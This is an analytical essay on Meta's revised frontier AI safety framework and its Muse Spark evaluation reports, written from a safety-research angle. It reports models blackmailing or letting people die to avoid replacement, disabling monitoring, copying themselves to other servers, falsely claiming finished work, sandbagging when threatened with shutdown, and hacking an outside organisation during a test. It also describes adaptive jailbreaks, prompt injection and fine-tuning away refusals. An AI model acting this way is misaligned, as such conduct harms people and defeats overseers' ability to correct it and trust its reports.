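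Meta first checks for fairly simple abilities. For the second failure, it gives a model a main task and a conflicting side task and sees whether it can do both well. If it can, Meta tries a harder version in which the model must also identify the monitoring system and evade it undetected. Meta treats the model as having this ability if Meta "cannot rule out" evasion with reasonable confidence. This requires evidence that the model is safe rather than evidence that it is dangerous, which is unusual in either version of the Framework.

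Meta has not yet set thresholds for other dangers. It lists nuclear and radiological weapons, AI control of drones and other machines, the gradual loss of human oversight, and AI that escapes containment as subjects for further research.

The last of these soon looked less remote, when Meta disclosed on 5 August 2026 that Muse Spark 1.1 had hacked an outside organisation during a test, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026). The testing company, Irregular, had failed to block internet access, and the model exploited a security flaw to break into the organisation's systems. The model did not have to defeat any barrier to get online, so this was not an escape in the full sense. But it caused harm outside the test, and the only scenarios Meta had listed for uncontained AI were among those it considered too immature to measure.

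### Coverage, reports and the people in charge

The 2026 Framework covers more models. The old definition depended on comparison with the most advanced models in the world, which may have excluded Llama 4 Maverick. A model now counts as frontier AI if it is reasonably likely to be more capable than Meta's own existing models in any of the three risk areas. It also counts if Meta used at least 10^26 mathematical operations to train it. For scale, 20,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about 145 days:

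10^26 / (20,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 1.25 × 10^7 seconds

The compute rule is valuable because optimism about what a model can do can't affect whether the rule applies. The rule depends on how much computing the training will use, which a company knows roughly before it starts.

Meta also promised a preparedness report for each frontier release. These reports should give test results before and after mitigations, describe how hard testers tried to elicit abilities and how much access outsiders had, and explain why Meta decided to deploy. They should also disclose any undesirable behaviour that training has encouraged. Meta can withhold trade secrets, but such a report would still disclose far more than Meta did about Maverick's dangerous capabilities, for which it gave no numbers.

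Meta promised to update a report promptly after a major incident, or when it publishes the weights of a model it had kept closed. The hacking incident in August is an obvious case for an update, so readers can test this promise by checking whether Meta has updated its report on Muse Spark 1.1. Meta also plans to give the authorities, "as appropriate", summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

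In 2025 an unnamed leadership team made the final decision on each release. Meta now assigns that decision to two positions, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, which makes it easier to hold someone responsible. But the Chief AI Officer supervises the director. One passage allows either to approve a deployment, while another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. No passage gives the director a veto.

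The protection for whistleblowers has a similar weakness. Employees will be able to report breaches of the Framework anonymously, and Meta promises not to retaliate against anyone who reports in good faith, but in April it was still developing the procedure. The reports will go to an internal governance team and to the same two executives, whose decisions may be the subject of the report. Insiders warned the leadership about Meta's platforms, and Béjar emailed Zuckerberg directly. They complained that nothing happened afterwards, and another internal channel does not solve that problem.

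The board committee that Zuckerberg announced in August could help, since it would approve the safety criteria for releases and audit compliance. In *Zuckerberg on his pro-AI manifesto*, Heath (2026) calls this a meaningful check but points out that Zuckerberg's extra voting power effectively lets him choose the board. In *The Future is for Everyone*, the essay that accompanied the announcement, Zuckerberg describes balance of power as "the foundation of safety", but no one else at Meta has enough votes to balance his.

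### The missing specification and a third name

Meta also promised a model specification, a public document describing how it wants its models to behave. The document would cover honesty, refusals, accepting shutdown and not seeking power over people, and Meta would test each model against it and publish the results. Meta set no deadline. Neither its April announcement nor its October post on Muse Spark Open mentions such a document, and it is unclear whether Meta has published one. Without one, outsiders cannot tell whether a model's odd behaviour is a fault or what Meta intended.

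By October, about six months after the April revision, Meta was using a new name for its rules. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), dated 15 October, reports that the company evaluated the model under its "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework" and that the model met the thresholds for release. It is unclear whether this name refers to a third set of rules or is a new title for the second.

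The difference matters because Meta was publishing weights it cannot take back. Under the April rules, it should have trained the model further in dangerous subjects and tested the safeguards against attackers who do the same. If Meta loosened those requirements before October, meeting the thresholds proves less. Meta promised in April to justify every change in its log, so readers of the new rules should be able to check whether it did loosen them.

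The October release also shows how loose the promise of timely reports is. Meta published the weights with a model card and said the full evaluation report would be "available soon". If outsiders later find a mistake in the report, people will already have copies of the model.

### Whether rivals softened their rules too

AI companies often revise their safety frameworks. By late 2025, METR listed the second version of OpenAI's framework, the third of Google DeepMind's and version 2.2 of Anthropic's. OpenAI's second version, from April 2025, was already structured much like Meta's new table. It required safeguards before deployment at its "High" level and during development at "Critical". Anthropic dropped its earlier pledge to pause training whenever it lacked adequate safeguards in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026.

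So Meta is not alone in retreating from "stop", and its history with Facebook and Instagram isn't needed to explain the change. The retreat better fits Rosenstein's argument that competing companies each loosen their limits because they expect the others to go ahead. But Meta also gave up a commitment that had set it apart. Stelling and colleagues had called its 2025 commitment to halt development clear, and had given no company a higher score on that point.

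## Muse Spark: the first model Meta reported as high risk

Muse Spark was the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs. It powers Meta AI, the company's chat assistant, and Meta kept the model's weights private. Before launch, Meta concluded that without safeguards, the model might help someone carry out a chemical or biological attack, but that its safeguards lowered this risk enough to release it.

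Meta does not seem to have publicly rated any earlier model as high risk. It published no preparedness reports before April 2026, and any rating it gave a Llama model stayed private.

### Trials on users and a change of rules

Meta gave early versions of Muse Spark to a small share of its products' users before the general launch. Meta explains in its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* that it ran preliminary risk assessments for these trials and turned on its chemical and biological safeguards before they began. It replaced the 2025 Framework on 7 April 2026. It launched Muse Spark the next day, according to Roya News' *Meta Launches New Artificial Intelligence Model Named "Muse Spark"* (2026). The safety report is dated 28 April, so unless Meta published an earlier version, people used the model for twenty days before outsiders could read why Meta thought it was safe.

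Meta writes that the trials followed the 2026 Framework's provisions for "controlled deployments", meaning trials on a limited percentage of users. But those rules were one day old at launch, so the trials began under the 2025 Framework unless they were extremely short or continued after 8 April while Meta was still widening access. The 2025 version counted use in Meta's products as a release and let only a core research team use a high-risk model until Meta had reduced the risk to moderate.

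This does not prove a breach, because the safeguards may already have brought the risk down to moderate, and the early versions may have been less capable than the final one. Meta's account of the trials omits the dates, the number of users and the risk rating of the versions they received, so outsiders cannot tell whether there was a breach.

Meta had also promised in the 2026 Framework that each preparedness report would document what it had learned from such trials. In the Muse Spark report, its first under the new rules, Meta postponed this requirement by promising to provide incidents, test results and monitoring findings from trials of "future" models.

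### How Meta reached "high"

Meta used two kinds of test for chemical and biological risk. One kind measures dual-use skills, which can serve both legitimate science and weapons development. Muse Spark scored 54% on a test of practical molecular biology, 50% on virology and 56% on dangerous human pathogens. By Meta's account, these scores were well above those of human experts and about level with those of the best models from OpenAI and Google. Llama 4 Maverick had scored 26% on the virology test.

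Another test, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could be useful for biological weapons. Muse Spark got 88% right, compared with about 60% for experts who answered a subset. But Maverick, which anyone had been able to download for a year, scored 86%. Meta acknowledges that these questions are now largely too easy for leading models and that it is hard to tell what score would matter in the real world.

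Meta therefore also worked with a consultancy, Faculty, to build 44 tasks around the obstacles that usually stop real attackers. Specialists wrote a scoring guide for each task. Meta called a model's help "possibly enabling" if its answers earned at least half the points on average, and "likely enabling" at 70%. It tested a version of Muse Spark without the usual safety training and used a modified prompt to overcome the refusals that remained.

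| Tasks on which the model's help was at least "possibly enabling" | Muse Spark | Strongest open-weight model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 10 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Biological threats | 8 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Planning and carrying out an attack | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 |

These scores are rough. Meta chose the cut-offs, and it ignored fatal mistakes in the answers because its experts could not agree on what counted as one, so some answers may look more useful than they are. But the model was tested without internet access or other tools, and having them would probably have raised its scores. A separate group of specialists read some of the answers and agreed that they could make an attack easier.

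Meta interpreted these ambiguous results cautiously. It decided it could not rule out that the model would contribute substantially to an attack, so it rated the model high risk.

Muse Spark gave useful help on 30 of the 44 tasks, and the open-weight model, which Meta does not name, did so on 29. Uplift studies under the 2025 Framework counted only what a model added to existing ones, so Muse Spark would have shown almost no uplift, and Meta could have argued for a moderate rating. Under the new test for high risk, Meta instead rated Muse Spark on how much help it gave.

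Meta did not fully assess whether Muse Spark could help skilled groups develop novel biological weapons, although it believes the model "may show similar risks" in that area. It postponed that work until a future release makes it necessary. Meta also did not test what attackers could do by retraining the model, because people who use a chat assistant never get its weights.

Skipping the retraining tests makes sense for a closed release only if nobody steals the weights. Meta lists its protections against theft in general terms and gives no evidence of how well they work. The rating is also weak evidence of how safe publishing the weights would be.

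### From "high" to "moderate or lower"

Meta's safeguards include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, detecting people who keep making them, and monitoring users' behaviour over time. Meta keeps some details secret so that attackers can't plan around the safeguards. The published evidence is mostly about refusals.

Meta AI refused 98.0% of the 501 biosecurity prompts in BioTIER, compared with 95.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, about 75% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and about 60% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Meta AI also refused 99.4% of the requests in Meta's own chemical weapons set. It did almost as well in other languages, where Llama Guard 4 had been much weaker.

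Meta then tried five well-known ways of disguising a request. With each one, Meta AI still refused at least 92.6% of the BioTIER prompts, far above the 40% in the Framework's acceptance figures.

However, all five were fixed templates, and a determined attacker adapts. To test this, Meta tried increasingly sophisticated attacks on each of 202 more general harmful requests, ending with an AI attacker that learned from its failures over several turns. The attacks eventually succeeded on 44.6% of the requests against Muse Spark alone and on 52% against Meta AI, the finished product. The success rate was 31.7% against Claude Opus 4.6, 37.6% against GPT-5.4 and 81.7% against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

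Adding the product's defences made the model easier to break. Meta traced this mainly to the product's standing instructions, which made the model more willing to comply with detailed requests. Meta rewrote the instructions before launch, which lowered the figure from 63% to 52%.

Meta left testing its chemical and biological safeguards against adaptive attacks to future work, which is a serious gap. Under the 2026 Framework, Meta should plan for attackers who use the best automated methods, even for closed models, and must have "strong additional evidence" of robustness before it releases a high-risk model. Its tests with five fixed attack templates do not provide strong evidence. Meta argues that automated attacks are much harder through a monitored chat interface, which is plausible. But the "moderate or lower" rating then depends partly on safeguards whose effectiveness outsiders cannot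 check.

The safeguards also made the product less useful. The fast version of Meta AI refused 30.3% of harmless cybersecurity questions, compared with 11.0% for Muse Spark alone. A company that cared only about pleasing users would not have accepted so many false refusals.

### Irregular's hacking tests

Meta rated Muse Spark's cyber risk as moderate. The model solved 79% of the CyBench hacking tasks within ten attempts, enough to trigger the Framework's harder tests. Irregular ran some of those harder tests independently.

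Irregular gave Muse Spark twenty attempts at each of 27 self-contained tasks, and the model solved 19 of them at least once. It solved none of the ten longer scenarios, which require an attacker to break into one computer and then move through a network. It sometimes got into the first machine but consistently failed to get further. Meta ran the same challenges with its own setup and found no significant difference in the results.

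Meta also checked whether its own testing was too weak, the fault that Google's researchers had found in CyberSecEval. Muse Spark scored 43.5% on CyberGym, while Anthropic had reported 66.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude scored 72.2% when Meta ran it in the set-up used for Muse Spark, so the gap reflects the model rather than the set-up. This gave Meta a much better basis for calling a model's abilities limited than it had in 2024.

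### The results that made Meta look worse than its rivals

Muse Spark did badly on Agentic Misalignment, a test in which a model oversees email at a fictional company. The model learns that the company plans to replace it or has goals that conflict with its own. In each of the 234 cases, the model can protect itself or its goal only by doing something harmful, such as blackmailing someone, leaking secrets or letting a person die.

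Muse Spark took a harmful action in 47.7% of cases. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did in 51.4%. Muse Spark's rate was below the Framework's example ceiling of 50%, but Meta's margin of error runs from about 43% to 52.5%, so the true rate could be above it. The ceiling applies only to models with certain abilities, so Muse Spark may not have had to meet it. Even so, a limit that allows this result provides little protection, given that two rivals scored zero.

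The model was also easier to hijack than its rivals. On AgentDojo, attackers' hidden instructions succeeded 11.7% of the time on the first attempt and 33.2% within five attempts. The first-attempt rates were 3.0% for Gemini, 2.0% for GPT-5.4 and 0.2% for Claude. Meta had also tested LlamaFirewall on AgentDojo, but it used a stronger, adaptive attacker for Muse Spark, so these figures are not comparable with the LlamaFirewall results.

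Meta describes its agent tests as a baseline for future products because Meta AI could not yet take many actions on a user's behalf. That is fair for AgentDojo's banking tasks, but less so for web search, since a chatbot can read a hostile page even if it cannot send money. In Meta's simpler search test, hidden instructions succeeded on the first attempt 22.2% of the time against Muse Spark and 0.5% against Claude. In a harder set of 30 cases, they succeeded 77.3% of the time against Muse Spark and 4.0% against Claude.

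A privacy result also stands out given Facebook's history with personal data. Meta tested whether a model that knows details about a user withholds them when disclosure would be inappropriate. On a worst-case measure, Muse Spark inappropriately disclosed 78.3% of the details at least once, compared with 82.9% for Claude and 5.1% for GPT-5.4.

Meta put most of these figures in a scorecard next to its competitors' results, even though some competitors did far better and Meta was hoping to catch up with them. That is stronger evidence of honesty than the unflattering results in CyberSecEval, where Meta's rivals had mostly failed too.

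### A model that recognises tests

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, examined Muse Spark before Meta published its report and found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen in any model. In its written reasoning, Muse Spark often called a scenario an "alignment test" and sometimes named Apollo as the likely author. It also cited being tested as a reason to behave well.

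This makes good results hard to trust, because the model might behave differently when it thinks no one is testing it. Apollo found that Muse Spark deceived or concealed information in 8% of cases on average, without being strongly pushed to. In one test with impossible coding tasks, 30% of the time it falsely claimed to have finished. But Apollo warned that the model's awareness of being tested "poses significant challenges" to interpreting these figures.

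The model behaved worse when Apollo gave it a strong incentive to pursue a goal. It tried to switch off its monitoring at what Meta calls "significant rates", and often copied itself to another server and replaced its intended successor. The scenarios were simple and artificial, so they don't show that the model would do this in real use.

Meta investigated by comparing answers in which the model's reasoning mentioned a possible test with answers in which it did not. It reports that awareness affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations. In all three, the model did better when it suspected a test:

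| Evaluation | Share of answers that mention a test | Result when they do | Result when they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining questions that have no answer | 8.5% | 82% correct | 57% correct |
| Describing images that are missing | 7.0% | 14% invented | 32% invented |
| Obeying the right instruction when two conflict | 6.8% | 87% | 82% |

The effect on the overall scores is small, because the model rarely mentioned a test. For the first row, if awareness caused the whole difference:

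inflation = share of aware answers × difference in score = 0.085 × 0.26 ≈ 0.02

The published score would be about two percentage points too high. This estimate counts only the cases in which the model wrote that it might be in a test. If it often detects tests without mentioning them, the true effect could be much larger.

The "3 of 20" figure is also less reassuring than it sounds. Meta's detailed comparison covers only ten evaluations, and in two of those the model mentioned a test only three times, too few to reveal a difference. The comparison also does not list MASK or Agentic Misalignment, the results a reader would most want to see, since these are the two tests for which the Framework has acceptance figures on loss of control. When Meta asked the model whether a task was a test, it identified 66% of the loss-of-control tasks as tests, compared with 33% of the chemical and biological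 ones.

So the 89.1% honesty score on MASK may be too high. If the model behaved better because it recognized the scenario as a test, the 47.7% on Agentic Misalignment may be too low.

A model that is aware of being tested might also deliberately do badly to seem less dangerous, which researchers call sandbagging. Meta looked for this in its chemical and biological tests. On each test, the model showed suspicion in at most 2.1% of its answers. When Meta told it that a high score could lead to restrictions or a shutdown, its scores fell by two to four percentage points on average, with a clear drop on two of six test sets. Under the strongest threat, 15.2% of its answers included reasoning about hiding or limiting its abilities.

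This problem does not undermine the high rating for chemical and biological risk, because sandbagging would only have made the model look safer, and Meta rated it high anyway. But sandbagging could have lowered the moderate ratings for cyberattacks and loss of control. Meta based the loss of control rating partly on tests of whether the model could pursue a hidden task while a monitor watched. The model completed both its assigned task and the hidden one without detection in only 8.8% of attempts. Meta acknowledges that a sophisticated enough model could fake such results convincingly, and that tests of behaviour alone cannot rule this out.

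### Muse Spark Contemplating and Muse Spark 1.1

On 3 June, Meta published the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers a version of Muse Spark that spends longer on hard problems and has several copies of the model work together. Meta kept the ratings it had given Muse Spark and relied on the same safeguards. It ran fewer tests, on the grounds that people could use this version only through a chat window. It did not repeat the hacking tests that require tools, and assumed that the results would be about the same. This more capable version refused slightly fewer BioTIER requests and was somewhat less honest on MASK.

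Meta opened Muse Spark 1.1 to outside programmers, who could connect it to their own tools and build agents with it. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (9 July 2026) adds cybersecurity to chemistry and biology as areas where Meta could not rule out high risk before safeguards. With safeguards, Meta again rated the remaining risk as moderate or lower.

| Measure | Muse Spark (April) | Contemplating (June) | Muse Spark 1.1 (July) |
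|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological risk before safeguards | High | High | High |
| Cyber risk before safeguards | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower | High not ruled out |
| BioTIER requests refused | 98.0% | 95.4% | 97.7% |
| Honesty on MASK | 89.1% | 82.5% | 95.7% |
| Harmful actions on Agentic Misalignment | 47.7% | – | 1.1% |
| Successful attacks on AgentDojo, first attempt | 11.7% | – | 0.7% |
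| CyBench tasks solved, first attempt | 65.4% | – | 92.9% |

The fall from 47.7% to 1.1% is probably the best evidence in these reports that Meta acts on bad results. In April, the company said it would work on self-preserving behaviour and prompt injection before giving the model more freedom to act. When it gave the model that freedom three months later, both results had improved greatly, as had the model's resistance to adaptive attackers on general harmful requests.

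Agentic Misalignment is a public test, and a model can learn to pass a public test without becoming safer in general. Muse Spark has a record of recognising tests, so this concern is more than theoretical. But Meta also had a self-interested reason to fix the underlying problem, since customers would not want an agent that blackmails people.

The July release of Muse Spark 1.1 also raised the question of novel biological weapons again. In April, Meta had said its tests covered the outcomes most relevant to a chat assistant that did not offer access for programmers. Muse Spark 1.1 did offer that access, but in its summary of the chemical and biological results, Meta applied the high rating to the same two outcomes as before, both of which involve known kinds of weapon.

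### The August 2026 incident

On 5 August, less than a month after that report, news came out that Muse Spark 1.1 had hacked an outside organisation. According to the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, the test was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model has to find a hidden piece of text in a practice system. A Meta spokesperson quoted by Willison (2026) blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for giving the model access to the internet.

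Accounts differ on how the news emerged. SiliconANGLE's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that Meta disclosed the incident without naming the model, and credits the news site The Information with identifying it as Muse Spark 1.1. In the news story that Willison quotes, a spokesperson confirms the breach. Meta volunteering the bad news would be better evidence that it is a careful company than Meta confirming what journalists had already found. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026) notes that Meta had launched Muse Code, its first coding agent, the day before.

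The extent of the damage is uncertain too. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, has published two AI-written summaries of the incident on its AI incident monitor. *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (OECD, 2026) mentions changes to the other company's systems, while *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (OECD, 2026) reports no damage.

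Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had been involved in similar breaches, so the incident is only weak evidence that Meta is more careless than its competitors. Muse Spark 1.1 had succeeded in only 0.5% of its attempts at Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios, yet it broke into a real organisation, so some real targets are evidently easier than those in the test. Meta had been right not to rule out high cyber risk a month earlier, even though the model scored far below its rivals.

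The "moderate or lower" rating after safeguards applies to the products people use, not to a test in which the developer may have turned some of those safeguards down. Such a test still has to be safe, and Meta was responsible for its own model even if Irregular made the mistake.

On 7 August, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester asked Zuckerberg for a detailed account by 7 September. She asked when Meta detected the breach, whether its staff were watching the test in real time, who could approve running a model with fewer refusals, and whether any Meta model had done something similar before. She also asked for the model's full instructions and reasoning, which would help show whether the model misidentified the company as part of the exercise or, far more worryingly, detected that it had left the test.

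The date of the breach also matters because Meta promised in the 2026 Framework that its preparedness reports would include evidence of risks from internal use before publication. If the breach happened before 9 July, either Meta did not know about it when it released Muse Spark 1.1 to programmers, or it knew and left it out of the report.

Two months after the incident, Meta outlined safeguards for Muse Wonder, which it intends for agents that act on people's behalf. Meta already could not rule out high risk in two areas for Muse Spark 1.1, so it would need a good explanation for giving a more capable successor a lower pre-safeguard risk rating. For an agent with access to someone's email and money, the more informative results are how often hidden instructions can hijack it and whether it behaves the same way when it does not suspect it is being tested.

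## Open-weight releases before and after the Framework

Meta judged Muse Spark safe enough to launch partly because Meta would be running and monitoring it. In October 2026, Meta published the weights of a later version, Muse Spark Open, and gave up that control over downloaded copies. A promise to withhold dangerous models is hardest to keep with open-weight releases, because the company cannot correct a mistake after publishing the weights.

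### What a developer loses with the weights

People start copying a model as soon as its developer publishes it. *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, for example, is a copy of Muse Spark Open that another company, Unsloth, converted to a format people can run on their own machines. That copy and every private download would still work if Meta took down its files.

Attackers can also remove a model's refusals with very little additional training, and the model keeps most of its knowledge. Researchers have done this to Llama models using only 51 harmful requests and compliant answers. *Can open-weight models ever be safe*, from the European think tank CFG, notes that removing refusals takes little expertise or money, and that Hugging Face already hosts thousands of "uncensored" versions of advanced models.

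One simple measure of the effect multiplies what a model knows by how often it is willing to answer:

usable dangerous ability = share of questions answered correctly × share of requests complied with

The first Muse Spark got 88% of the WMDP-Bio questions right, and Meta AI failed to refuse 2% of the BioTIER prompts. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate of how often a dangerous question would get a correct answer, 0.88 × 0.02 ≈ 0.018. If an attacker trained away every refusal, the figure would be 0.88, about fifty times as high. If Meta had halved the failures to 1% before publishing the weights, the first figure would fall to about 0.009, but the figure after retraining would still be 0.88. These numbers are rough, because the two tests use different questions and WMDP-Bio is too easy to reveal much about real weapons, but they show why a refusal rate means little once a determined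 attacker has the weights.

### From the LLaMA leak to Llama 4

In February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA, the first model in the series, to approved researchers for non-commercial use. Within about a week, someone had posted the weights publicly online. Meta sent takedown notices but could not stop copies from circulating. The LLaMA paper reported tests for bias, toxic language and truthfulness, but none for whether the model could help with weapons or hacking.

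Meta released Llama 2 deliberately in July 2023, for commercial use as well as research. Its paper describes attempts by more than 350 people to provoke bad behaviour, and mentions tests of whether the model would help with nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons, but gives no scores for them. Meta published more about its testing of Llama 3 in 2024. Besides the hacking study with 62 employees, it ran a study in which small teams planned fictional chemical or biological attacks, and reported no significant uplift from the model. When it released Llama 4 in April 2025, two months after publishing the 2025 Framework, Meta again described its tests without giving numbers.

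These releases were probably reasonable, given how little the models of the time could help an attacker. But the published evidence was thin for decisions that Meta could not reverse, and that evidence did not steadily improve.

Zuckerberg defended Meta's open-weight releases in a July 2024 letter. He argued that open models would be safer because more people could examine them. He also argued that giving models away did not undercut Meta's revenue, because the company did not rely on selling access to them.

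### The July 2025 statement and the closed Muse Spark

A year later, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. The technology site The Decoder took this as a sign that Meta would stop releasing its most advanced models the way it had released Llama.

The business reason for openness had weakened by then too. *Meta Superintelligence* (Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025), published earlier that month, described DeepSeek, a Chinese company, taking Meta's lead in open-weight models as a "real wake-up call" for Meta. Meta had responded by buying 49% of the data company Scale AI for nearly $15 billion. Spending this much to catch up gave Meta a reason to keep the results to itself.

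Zuckerberg also did not say which capabilities would lead Meta to keep a model closed, so Meta could have released or withheld almost any model afterwards without contradicting his statement.

Meta kept Muse Spark's weights private when it released the model in April 2026. *Life After Llama* describes the launch as a pivot away from open weights, and adds that the model was Meta's first in a year and fell short in coding and agent work. Meta skipped the tests of hostile retraining because users would never have the weights, which suggests it decided on a closed release before it finished assessing the risks, rather than in response to a bad test result. Keeping the model closed was still the safer choice, but it doesn't show that the "high" rating would have stopped an open release if Meta had wanted one.

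### Muse Glimmer

Meta returned to open weights on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model trained on data from the Muse Spark series. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026), Meta's engineers compressed it to under 20 gigabytes, so it runs on a computer with one consumer graphics card. In an essay published the same day, Zuckerberg argued for distributing superintelligence widely instead of centralising it. He also asked the US government to remove obstacles to open models, of which Glimmer was a timely and fairly harmless example.

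The model's description, Meta's *Muse-Glimmer-30B-GGUF*, explains that Glimmer falls outside the 2026 Framework because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta assessed it anyway "as a matter of prudence" and rated all three risks moderate or lower. On three tests of biological knowledge, it did worse than a model of about the same size that Google had already opened:

| Model | Practical molecular biology | Dangerous human pathogens | Virology |
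|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer (30B) | 41.5% | 52.3% | 37.0% |
| Google's Gemma 4 (31B) | 50.6% | 54.0% | 43.5% |
| Alibaba's Qwen3.6 (27B) | 45.9% | 48.7% | 33.7% |
| Muse Spark, April 2026 | 54.4% | 55.7% | 49.7% |

An attacker therefore gained little from Glimmer. Meta tested only the chemical and biological risks directly and inferred the other two ratings from Muse Spark's. That inference is sensible for the model as published, but an attacker can train Glimmer for hacking, which nobody outside Meta could do to Muse Spark.

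The exemption is more worrying than the model. Glimmer scored well above Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta had opened in 2025 and which scored 26% on the virology test. Glimmer was still exempt because Meta had a stronger model on its own servers. As Meta's closed models improve, increasingly capable open models could be exempt for the same reason, unless their training passes the computing limit. The sensible comparison for an open release is with the models people can already download.

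Meta also advises developers to put further guardrails around Glimmer. On a version of AgentDojo, hidden instructions hijacked Glimmer in 28.4% of attempts, compared with 25.6% for Gemma and 40.3% for Qwen.

### Muse Spark Open: which model Meta published

Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, about 27 times as many as Glimmer, and uses 42 billion of them for each token. *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), by the Meta team behind the PyTorch software for building AI models, identifies it as Muse Spark 1.2, which Meta had launched in August. Before releasing the weights, Meta trained the model further to resist misuse when it runs without external filters.

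Meta had announced the plan on 10 August, five days after the news that the previous version, Muse Spark 1.1, had hacked an outside organisation. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported that in early September Meta still planned to publish 1.2 but had not decided about the new version, 1.3. Announcing the release in advance made it harder to cancel, because Meta would have had to explain the reversal publicly if the final tests had gone badly.

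The version numbers also make the published model look further behind than it may be. Muse Spark Open shares its base model with version 1.3, so much of the difference comes from later training. On the day of the release, PyTorch added support for training the open model further. Reproducing Meta's work on 1.3 would not be easy for outsiders, but they would start from a model with the same base.

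### How dangerous it was before safeguards

Meta reported "strong safeguards across risk categories measured" at launch, but its announcement does not include a risk rating from before the safeguards were applied.

The nearest rating is for Muse Spark 1.1 in July, when Meta could not rule out high risk from either chemical and biological misuse or cyberattacks. Meta built the newer version, 1.2, for coding and long autonomous tasks. Without safeguards, it is probably at least as dangerous as 1.1.

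With the closed versions, Meta brought the risk down through several layers of protection. Most of them don't survive publication:

| Safeguard | Meta's own app | A hosting company's service | A private copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse | Works | Works | Works until someone retrains the model |
| Filters on requests and answers | Meta runs them | The host may run them | The user can leave them out |
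| Watching for repeated misuse | Meta does it | The host may do it | Nobody does it |
| Repairing or withdrawing the model | Meta can | The host can | Meta cannot |

The extra safety training helps in the cases in the first two columns and when people download the model and never alter it, which probably covers most users. Several companies, including Together AI and Groq, offered Muse Spark Open through their own services from the first day, and stronger refusals protect the public on those services even if the host adds no filter.

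A small group could still run a private copy, however. At eight bits per weight the model is 816 gigabytes, and Meta advertises that it can run on two of Apple's Mac Studio desktop computers, which have up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. Meta presents this as the freedom to use an advanced model at home, and it also means that no host needs to see the user's prompts. Retraining a model this large takes more equipment than running it, but attackers can rent equipment, and some methods need less because they train only a small set of added weights.

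Researchers are working on safety training that attackers cannot remove by retraining the model, but no method is reliable yet. Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data looks more promising, because retraining cannot easily draw out knowledge the model never acquired. Meta's additional training could not filter that data, because it came after the base model was finished.

### Whether Meta tested it as an attacker would

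It is unclear whether Meta put Muse Spark Open through the hostile retraining that the 2026 Framework requires before an open release. The announcements mention only the extra safety training and the evaluations.

The result would be hard to square with the earlier ratings. Hostile retraining removes refusals and may add skills, and it seldom makes a model know less. As a rule, then:

risk after hostile retraining ≥ risk before safeguards

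If the risk before safeguards was high, it should still be high after retraining, and Meta should have kept the weights. Meta might have reached a lower rating in several ways:

- More thorough tests may have settled the doubt. The earlier ratings were cautious, and meant only that Meta could not rule out high risk.
- The new safety training may have withstood retraining. That would be an important technical advance, and Meta would have had every reason to announce it.
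- Meta may have compared the model with other open models and found that it added little to what attackers already had.
- The thresholds may have changed along with the framework's name.

The comparison with other open models seems the most likely explanation, because in April Meta had found one that helped with almost as many attack tasks as Muse Spark did. That would be a respectable argument, but it would also return to reasoning Meta had partly given up in the 2026 revision, that a company could excuse its own model by pointing to a rival's.

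The full evaluation report should settle this. Meta promised it "soon" on 15 October, but there is no clear sign that Meta had published it by early December. If it had not, the seven-week delay would be hard to reconcile with Meta's promise of prompt updates when it opens a closed model.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI faced a similar decision in August 2025 with its open-weight model gpt-oss. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how its researchers simulated an attacker by training the model to be as dangerous as they could make it, a method they call malicious fine-tuning.

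For biology, OpenAI's researchers collected tasks related to creating threats and trained gpt-oss on them with access to web browsing. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. For cybersecurity, they had the model practise hacking competitions in a coding environment. They then compared the retrained model with closed and open models.

Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level in both areas. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss may have added slightly to the biological ability already available, but not substantially. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

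The comparison with o3 is the more valuable of the two because it doesn't depend on what rivals have released, which avoids the problem of each company going slightly beyond the last one's model. However, it is only sound if OpenAI rated o3 correctly. The study also covered only two kinds of risk, and OpenAI's own staff ran it with 2025 methods, while attackers can keep trying better ones as long as the weights exist.

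OpenAI had an easier case to make than Meta. In a study published the day it released gpt-oss, OpenAI could show that the model stayed below the dangerous level after hostile training. Meta had been unable to rule out that its closed Muse Spark models were already at that level before any such training. A model that starts at a higher level of risk needs stronger evidence of safety, but Meta has so far given the public less evidence than OpenAI.

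### Safety and commerce in the choice of what to open

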